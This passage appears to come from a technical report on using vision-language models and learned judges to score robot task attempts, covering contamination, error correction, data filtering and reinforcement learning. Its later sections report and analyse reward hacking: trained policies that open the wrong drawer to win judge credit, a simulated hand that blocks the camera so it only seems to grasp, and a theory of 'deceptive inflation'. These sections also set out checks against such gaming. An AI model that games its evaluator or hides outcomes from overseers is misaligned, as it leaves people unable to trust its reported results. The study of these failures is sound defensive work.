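Results from Memmel and colleagues show that the weakness affects real comparisons. The table gives two measures for their own set of 54 attempts, including Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final scores rank the attempts by outcome.

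| Method | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only (from the definitions) | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single prompt | 0.962 | about 0.44 |
| Robometer | 0.945 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Describe and Assess | 0.914 | 0.67 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.780 | 0.43 |
| TOPReward | 0.490 | 0.24 |
| GVL | 0.014 | 0.27 |

The elapsed-time program scales time from 0 to 1, so every attempt ends with the same score and the program's tau is zero. Of the real methods, the single prompt has the highest value-order correlation, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick it over Describe and Assess, which is much better at ranking outcomes.

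### Recordings the model may have seen

Test results can also be misleading if the model's training data included the test recordings or their labels, which is called contamination. The model may then recognize an attempt or its setting, and its score will overstate how well it judges new attempts. Contamination is hard to rule out for commercial models because their developers rarely publish a full list of training data.

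Memmel and colleagues suspect contamination in Gemini 4 Argon because their prompting method improved its rankings on their own recordings but not on a public set that Robometer's developers had held out from training. They also note that Google advertises the model for estimating a robot's progress.

This is a hypothesis, and the results have other possible explanations. Argon already had the highest score on the public set, so it may have had little left to gain. The two sets also contain different tasks, and the method may suit one set better than the other. Training on similar recordings, rather than the same ones, could also produce this pattern. Only Google could settle this, by checking its training data.

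The public set's name, RBM-EVAL-OOD, may give developers false reassurance. "OOD" here means "out of distribution" relative to Robometer's training data. Another company's model may still have trained on the recordings.

New recordings are the best protection against contamination, but only until they are made public. Memmel and colleagues have published their 54 attempts, so future models may train on them. A laboratory that tests a judge on its own attempts can keep the recordings and labels private. It should keep the test attempts separate from those it uses to write the prompt or choose the acceptance threshold, because tuning on the test set also inflates the score.

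### How AutoEval checked its classifier

AutoEval shows how much a reasonable check can miss. In each trial, a policy attempts a task, a classifier judges the final image, and a second policy resets the scene for the next trial. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier by fine-tuning PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM, on about 1,000 labelled images per scene. In some scenes it could also output "invalid", for instance when an object was out of the robot's reach.

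Zhou and colleagues tested each AutoEval classifier on about 100 images kept out of training, and on every image recorded while a person steered the robot. They used a classifier only if its accuracy was above 95%. If it fell short, they collected images it had misjudged and trained it again. This test assessed the classifier separately, although Navasardyan and colleagues write that AutoEval's evaluation did not isolate it. Zhou and colleagues published only the threshold, without separate error rates for successes and failures. The test is also small. If a classifier gets 96 of 100 images right, its true accuracy could be from about 90% to 98%.

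Zhou and colleagues then compared AutoEval's success counts with human counts for six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts for each combination. The average correlation was 0.942. Over all 1,500 attempts, AutoEval counted 408 successes and people counted 379, so the overall success rates differed by about two percentage points. The differences were larger on two of the tasks.

| Policy | Closing a drawer, AutoEval | Closing a drawer, people | Folding a cloth, AutoEval | Folding a cloth, people |
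|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 46 | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Open π0 | 46 | 45 | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 18 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 49 | 49 | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the cloth task, AutoEval counted four times as many successes for Open π0 as people did and ranked it second instead of fourth. The counts imply a correlation of 0.72 on this task and at least 0.99 on each of the other four, so the average hides the poor ranking on the cloth task. High correlations are also easy to get when the policies differ as much as they do on the drawer task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that correlations across four policies in WorldEval, which tests policies in generated video, measure agreement about policies, not about individual attempts.

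It is unclear whether people scored the same attempts as AutoEval. The paper describes 50 attempts for each evaluation method, which suggests the attempts were separate. But the human and AutoEval counts are identical in 18 of the 30 combinations, including 47 for one policy and 38 for another, which would be very unlikely with separate attempts.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 trials in which Open π0 had to put a toy eggplant in a blue sink. AutoEval recorded a false success in three of them, and they attribute these errors to the scene not being reset. If the eggplant is already in the sink when a trial starts, the final image can show it there whatever the policy does. Also running the classifier on the first image would catch this. Open π0 succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at this task in the main comparison, so the 50 examined trials probably included few failures, and AutoEval may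 have missed a large share of them.

### Correcting a measured success rate

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the success rate it reports to the true one. The judge's "success" verdicts come from two places, the successes it recognizes and the failures it wrongly accepts:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

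measured rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The judge from the invented test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55. If a policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, the judge marks 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.65 of them as successes. The correction gives (0.65 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40, the true rate.

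Suppose someone moves the camera, so that the view hides the outcome in 70% of failures instead of 40%. With the error rates from the test, specificity falls to 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40. If sensitivity stays at 0.95, the judge reports a success rate of 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74 for the same policy. The old correction gives (0.74 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ 0.50 = 0.58. The developer would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved by 18 percentage points.

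With these error rates, the measured rate must be between 0.45, the share of failures that the judge accepts, and 0.95, the share of successes it accepts. A measured rate well outside that range shows that the error rates have changed. But 0.74 is inside the range, so this check would not detect the moved camera.

Even when nothing has changed, the correction magnifies uncertainty. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0.50 here, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a two-point error in the corrected rate. For a judge at chance, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Uncertainty about specificity matters even more. If the developer estimated the specificity of 0.55 from only 50 failures, the true value could be between 0.41 and 0.69, and the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

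At a success rate of 40%, a developer has to label about 83 attempts to find 50 failures. From those labels alone, the developer could estimate the success rate at 40%, give or take 11 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. So the correction is worthwhile mainly when the developer can reuse the same error rates for many later batches, which is safe only if those rates stay the same.

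A judge's error rates may differ between policies, even with the same camera, task and classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' cloth task, all 50 attempts by SuSIE-LL failed, and AutoEval accepted none of them. For Open π0, people counted 47 failures, and AutoEval counted nine more successes than they did. If both scored the same attempts, AutoEval accepted at least nine of those 47 failures, for a specificity of at most 0.81. A likely reason is that a more capable policy leaves more half-folded cloths, which are harder to judge than untouched ones. A developer who measures specificity on a weak policy could overestimate it for a stronger one.

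### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids reusing old error rates by combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable labels from the same batch. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine many simulated attempts with a few real ones. The method doesn't depend on where the predictions come from, so a judge's verdicts can replace the simulated results.

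With a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the estimate is

success rate = average verdict on the unlabelled attempts + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled attempts

Badithela and colleagues call the second term the rectifier because it removes the bias of the first. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and people label 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge accepts 65% of the other 900. Among the 100, the judge accepts 63 and people find 39 successes, so the rectifier is 0.39 − 0.63 = −0.24. The estimated success rate is 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41.

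A poor judge leaves the estimate unbiased but doesn't make it more precise. The table compares two judges, assuming a true success rate of 40% and the usual large-sample approximation.

| Evidence | 95% margin | Hand labels needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, no judge | ±9.6 points | 100 |
| 100 labels and 900 verdicts, specificity 0.55 | ±9.9 points | 95 |
| The same, with each verdict given half weight | ±8.4 points | 131 |
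| 100 labels and 900 verdicts, specificity 0.95 | ±5.4 points | 312 |

Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.95, but one has a specificity of only 0.55. Using that judge's verdicts at full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the 100 labels alone. Multiplying its verdicts by 0.5 in both terms keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it as precise as about 131 labels would alone. The other judge, which has a much higher specificity, makes the estimate as precise as about 312 labels would.

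Badithela and colleagues saved a similar amount by using simulators, needing 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach similar bounds on a policy's success rate. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To limit the loss of precision from a bad simulator, they propose a version that uses a quarter of the allowed error probability for an interval based on the real trials alone. Their intervals are valid for small samples, but the approximation in the table may not be.

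The guarantee holds only if the labelled and unlabelled attempts come from the same distribution. If the developer keeps last month's rectifier of −0.25 after the camera has moved, the estimate becomes 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49, which is closer to the true rate of 0.40 than the old correction's 0.58 but still wrong. With 100 labels from the new batch, the rectifier would be about −0.34 and the estimate about 0.40. The method can therefore still correct for a judge that has become worse, as long as the labels come from the new batch.

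People also have to label a random sample of attempts. If they skip the ones they find hard to label, the rectifier measures the judge's errors only on the easy ones, and the judge's errors on the rest go uncorrected. Someone has to look into the bowl after each sampled attempt, so they have to choose the sample before the scene is reset.

### When to test again

Reasons to repeat the test include a moved camera, a new task, a new policy, and a new version of the judge or its prompt. *Physical AI* notes that an evaluator needs a new check after a policy update, even if the evaluator itself hasn't changed, because the updated policy can reach states that the original validation didn't cover.

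Small spot checks can miss serious changes. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.55 to 0.40 with 80% probability takes about 170 labelled failures before the change and another 170 after it. For a planned camera move, filming the same attempts from both positions requires fewer labelled failures, because the judge's verdicts on each attempt can be compared directly.

Rerunning a policy whose success rate is known can also reveal a change, though not its cause. Zhou and colleagues ran Open π0 on the drawer task nine times in a row, with 50 attempts each time. The scores stayed within about 10% for seven runs, then fell after roughly eight hours. They attribute the fall to overheated motors and now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. A failing judge could have produced the same drop, so a developer who notices one should have people label some of the new attempts before attributing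 it to the robot or the policy.

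## Which decisions the verdicts can support

A judge that is wrong about one attempt in four may be good enough for one purpose and harmful for another. Much depends on how strongly the use selects for the judge's errors. Someone who uses the judge to pick the best of five existing recordings is exposed only to its errors on those five. A training algorithm has the robot make thousands of new attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find errors that were rare at the start. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the more a use optimises against the judge, the more closely the judge's scores must follow the task state.

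### Choosing among recordings

To pick the best of several recordings of a task as a demonstration, a developer only needs the judge to rank them correctly. RRM-Bench-1K has 28 tasks whose executions differ in how much of the task the robot completed by the end. For each task, Liang and colleagues selected the execution with the highest final score from the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol's top-scored execution was the most complete one in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 82%, and Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder 75%. TOPReward, at 38%, did worse than chance. With only 28 tasks, the gap between Sol and Flora-Rewarder is about three tasks.

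Picking the attempt with the highest score becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. If 2% of all attempts are failures that the judge scores above every success, a set of 10 attempts has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them. A set of 200 has a 98% chance, so a developer who picks its top-scored attempt will almost certainly pick a failure.

Liang and colleagues also measured false credit, the share of failed executions that score at least as high as the median completed execution of the same task. They used 34 failures in which the robot's motion had no effect or broke a constraint in the instruction, such as the destination. False credit is therefore the share of these failures that would pass a threshold strict enough to reject about half of the real successes.

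| Judge | False credit on the 34 failures | Full completions in the top tenth of all executions |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 87% |
| Robometer | 9% | 100% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 40% |
| Random ranking | not applicable | 47% |

VLAC-Cut, the best single-view specialist at detecting drops in progress, gave false credit to 50% of these failures. RoboReward detected the fewest drops of any specialist scored on them, yet 93% of the recordings in its top tenth were full completions. A developer selecting recordings should therefore not choose a judge by how well it tracks progress within them.

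### Filtering training data

Keeping only the top-scored tenth of executions worked well for several judges, but RRM-Bench-1K has fewer than 220 separate executions, so that tenth is at most 22. A judge whose picks fail one time in ten would still have no failures among 22 picks about 10% of the time. The ranking also combines tasks, so if a judge scores drawer tasks higher than peg tasks, the top tenth may contain only successes but hardly any peg tasks.

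More often, a developer sets a threshold and keeps everything above it. The quality of what remains then depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds:

share of failures among accepted attempts = (1 − s) × f ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × f]

When a judge selects a policy's attempts as training examples, failures make up a larger share of the selected set if the policy is weak, which is when it most needs good examples. Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. The judge accepts 180 successes and 240 failures, so 57% of the selected set are failures. If the policy succeeded 80% of the time, the same judge would accept 720 successes and 60 failures, and 8% of the set would be failures.

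To bring failures below 10% of the set for the weak policy, the judge could accept no more than 2.5% of them. Raising the threshold helps if false credit is low. At a threshold that keeps half of the successes, a judge that passes 6% of failures would leave a set with 32% failures. One that passes 72% would leave 85%, which is worse than the 80% in the unfiltered data. (These two rates come from failures chosen to be difficult, so an ordinary batch would probably give better results.)

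In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used progress scores to filter training data for real robots. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks with an existing policy and scored up to ten frames from each attempt for progress. They then averaged the three highest frame scores to get a score for the attempt. They copied the best-scoring attempts so that these counted more in training, cut other good ones off shortly after their scores peaked, and discarded the rest. Finally, they trained the policy to imitate what remained. They used two sets of scores, one from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning and one from LRM, a version of the same model fine-tuned to estimate progress.

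| Task | Success before | After filtering with Qwen3-VL | After filtering with LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials. Seven fewer successes on the can task could be chance, but the fall from 28 to 11 on the drawer task is too large to be chance. The same untuned judge with the same prompt made one policy much worse and another almost perfect, so a filter's success on one task is poor evidence that it is safe for another.

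It is unclear why the drawer policy got worse. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the selected attempts were real successes. They also didn't train a policy on a random selection or on one labelled by people, so some of the gains could come from the extra training itself. This matters because LRM did badly on RRM-Bench-1K, where its progress score gave false credit to 56% of the 34 failures. LRM may be more accurate on Wu and colleagues' tasks, or the gains may have depended less on the filter than the table suggests.

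### Stopping and retrying a robot

A verdict used during an attempt has to arrive in time to act on. If a cup tips over while the robot is filling it, even an accurate alarm is useless once the water has run out. Wu and colleagues timed their models on a workstation graphics card. A progress score took 0.36 seconds, and a comparison of two frames with written reasoning took about seven. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels less than 4 cm while the model produces the score and about 70 cm while it makes the comparison.

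False alarms are as much of a problem as late ones, because a monitor gives many verdicts per attempt. On steps where the task was advancing, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported a setback 8% of the time in pair queries, and the median single-view specialist did so 25% of the time. If errors on different steps were independent, Sol would raise at least one false alarm in 71% of attempts with 15 advancing steps, and the specialist would in 99%. The developer could require two alarms in a row before stopping the robot, but Liang and colleagues found that most setbacks are short, so this rule would miss many of them.

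Sequence queries raised fewer false alarms, but those results come from finished videos, where the model had images from both before and after each setback. A monitor running alongside the robot would have only the images from before it.

A robot that retries also needs a verdict after each step. If the judge wrongly reports that the apple is in the bowl, the robot puts the lid on an empty bowl, and every later step starts from a state that the policy was not meant to handle. If the judge misses a success, the robot repeats a step it has already completed, and reaching for the apple again may tip the bowl over.

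In a hypothetical task with five steps, the policy succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and the robot repeats a step until the judge accepts it. On each try, the chance of an accepted success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of an accepted failure is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The judge therefore accepts 78% of tries, and 0.06 ÷ 0.78 = 7.7% of those are failures. Over five steps, the chance that the robot moves on from at least one failed step is 33%, compared with 67% for a robot that never checks.

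So even a mediocre judge can make retrying worthwhile, provided that each retry starts from a clean scene and the judge doesn't repeat its mistake. More than a third of the retries would be unnecessary because the step had already succeeded. Before a step that is hard to undo, such as gluing or cutting, a 7.7% chance that the previous step failed unnoticed may still be too high.

Some training methods use a judge's verdict to end an attempt. Robometer's developers recommend stopping when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied that rule to simulated attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The rule was more likely to stop an attempt when the robot opened the drawer above instead (89%) than when it succeeded (73%).

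### Training a policy on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces many variations of its behaviour, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge scores some kind of failure as a success, that failure becomes more likely too. The policy only has to produce the failure occasionally for this to happen, even if it has no representation of the judge or its weaknesses.

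Luo and colleagues measured this by training policies on a judge's scores and counting the outcomes from the simulator's record, which the judge never receives. In the main task, an attempt succeeded if the policy opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It was a wrong-object failure if the policy did not do that and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Luo and colleagues then tested the starting policy and every trained one from the same 512 starting conditions. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

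| What the policy was trained on | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training on Robometer made the policy better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed. Both changes appeared in all five Robometer runs. The rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with training on the simulator's measure (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0).

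A standard test of Robometer would not have given a warning either. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC for successes against all failures was a healthy 0.850. That figure is a weighted average of two very different ones. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures and 352 (83%) were other failures, mostly attempts that achieved little:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer was excellent at rejecting attempts that achieved little, but close to chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. The easy failures were so common that the overall results obscured its weakness at identifying the right drawer.

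The easy failures also explain why the wrong drawer became more common. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The optimal policy then multiplies each attempt's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts, even if success scores higher.

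On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The calculation below uses β = 0.5 and assigns each attempt the average score for its type.

| Outcome | Starting share | Weight e^(r/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
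| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

Both high-scoring outcomes become more common, and the third becomes less common. In the experiment, successes reached about 27% and wrong-object failures 25%. The value of β is only illustrative, so the calculation explains the direction of the changes but not their size.

Optimising harder for the judge's score can reverse the gain in success. In a separate set of runs, Luo and colleagues trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed random inputs to an unchanged policy. In one of these runs, the average score from Robometer rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector trained on the simulator's measure reached 54 successes, so the policy could do the task.

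The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

#### A check before training

The explanation depends only on the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can test for the problem before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common.

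Which attempts the wrong ones could replace depends on the task. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target, and predicted before training which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they flagged and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

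The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the check can only test for failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. It would miss a new failure that appears during training, so a developer should also keep labelling a sample of attempts as training proceeds.

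Luo and colleagues found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and sends those to the judge. The wrong drawer then appears closed, in its original position, and earns no reward. On the flagged arrangement, this reduced wrong stacks from 20% to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. It can't fix errors about the named object itself, such as a peg that stops 3 mm short, because that object stays where it is when the images are rendered again.

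#### When an inaccurate judge still helps

A policy can improve even when its judge misses most successes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a robot policy entirely inside a learned video simulator. Qwen3-VL judged each generated video five times. The reward was 1 if at least four verdicts were "success" and 0 otherwise, a rule meant to limit false successes.

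The judge was also tested on about 10,000 ordinary simulated attempts for each of four groups of tasks. The table gives the precision and recall of its "success" verdicts for two of the groups.

| Group of tasks | Precision | Recall | Policy's success before | After, simulator with no data from these tasks | After, simulator with ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 90.6% | 91.8% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 60.2% |
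| New goals | 61.1% | 24.5% | 52.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% |

With the first simulator, the policy gained 8 points on tasks where the judge was poor but barely improved on tasks where the judge was accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the simulator, which depicted unfamiliar objects too badly for an accurate judge to help much.

The second result is less strange given that Wang and colleagues' algorithm compares each attempt with others in a group of eight, and so depends on whether successes receive the reward more often than failures do. If half of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 24.5% mean that the judge accepted 24.5% of successes and about 16% of failures, which is a weak signal in the right direction. The signal would become harmful if the accepted failures were of one kind that the policy could learn to repeat, as with the drawers.

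Wang and colleagues also tested a worse judge, a small classifier trained on ten successful demonstrations per group. When they used it as the reward, average success across all four groups fell from 43.4% to 31.7%, whereas Qwen3-VL raised it to 49.4% in the same simulator. Success with Qwen3-VL reached 52.3% when they added a check, replaying each apparently successful attempt with different random noise and discarding it if the second verdict was "failure". On a real robot arm, training with Qwen3-VL's verdicts raised average success on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 trials per task.

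Gains were smaller when Wu and colleagues used judges as rewards in an ordinary simulator. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time, the LRM-trained one 58.9%, and one trained on the simulator's own reward 60.7%. Policies trained on RoboReward-8B and TOPReward fell to 53.4% and 51.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points are weak evidence for or against any one judge. Both papers report only success rates, which would not reveal a rise in one particular kind of failure.

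### When the policy controls what the judge sees

In the drawer experiments, the judge misread something in plain view. A policy can also raise its score by changing what the camera records. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In OpenAI's account of the work, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

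Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. A human evaluator sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest and scores the attempt by its expected value under that belief. The score can therefore be too high or too low. Averaged over a policy's attempts:

judged value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

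Training pushes up the judged value. If the policy with the highest judged value isn't the one with the highest true value, it must have a larger average overestimate than the truly best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it more and its judged value rises. They call it overjustification when the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimates in a way that lowers its true value. Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

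Suppose the task is to put an apple in a bowl. An attempt is worth 1 if the apple ends up in the bowl and 0 if it ends up elsewhere. The judge gives the correct score if the inside of the bowl is visible at the end, and 0.6 if it isn't.

| Behaviour | True value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot moves its gripper away, succeeds 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
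| Clumsy robot leaves its gripper over the bowl, succeeds 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Skilled robot uses a bowl with a high rim, succeeds 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Skilled robot also tilts that bowl towards the camera, which wastes time worth 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Training would move the clumsy robot from the first row to the second, which is deceptive inflation, and the skilled robot from the third row to the fourth, which is overjustification. If the developer needs to know whether each attempt worked, the evidence from tilting the bowl may be worth more than the time it takes. The theory counts tilting as a loss only because the stated goal gives evidence no value of its own.

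Only some of the assumptions Lang and colleagues made about people hold for a VLM. Like a person, a VLM judge scores the recording rather than the task state. The equation is just arithmetic, so it applies to any judge whose scores are on the same scale as the true values. It applies even to the drawers, where wrong-object failures had an average true value of 0 and an average score of 0.61, although nothing was hidden.

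The assumption that the evaluator has consistent beliefs fits VLM judges less well. Lang and colleagues' evaluator knows what each outcome is worth and errs only about what it can't see. VLM judges also misread visible evidence, and on recordings that showed nothing of the task, the same models gave different answers to pair and sequence queries. This weakens the case for one possible remedy in the theory, modeling the evaluator's beliefs and using them to infer the true values. The theory also doesn't predict how fast either problem appears, because its result is about the best-scoring policy and a real training run usually stops well short of that.

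A developer can reduce the policy's control over the camera's view. After each attempt, a fixed program could move the arm out of the way before the camera takes the last image, so that the policy can't hide the bowl by leaving the gripper over it. A second camera whose images never reach the judge could show whether the policy is learning to hide its results. If the main camera's view of the bowl is blocked in 10% of accepted attempts before training and in 40% afterwards, someone should check the bowl itself before training continues.
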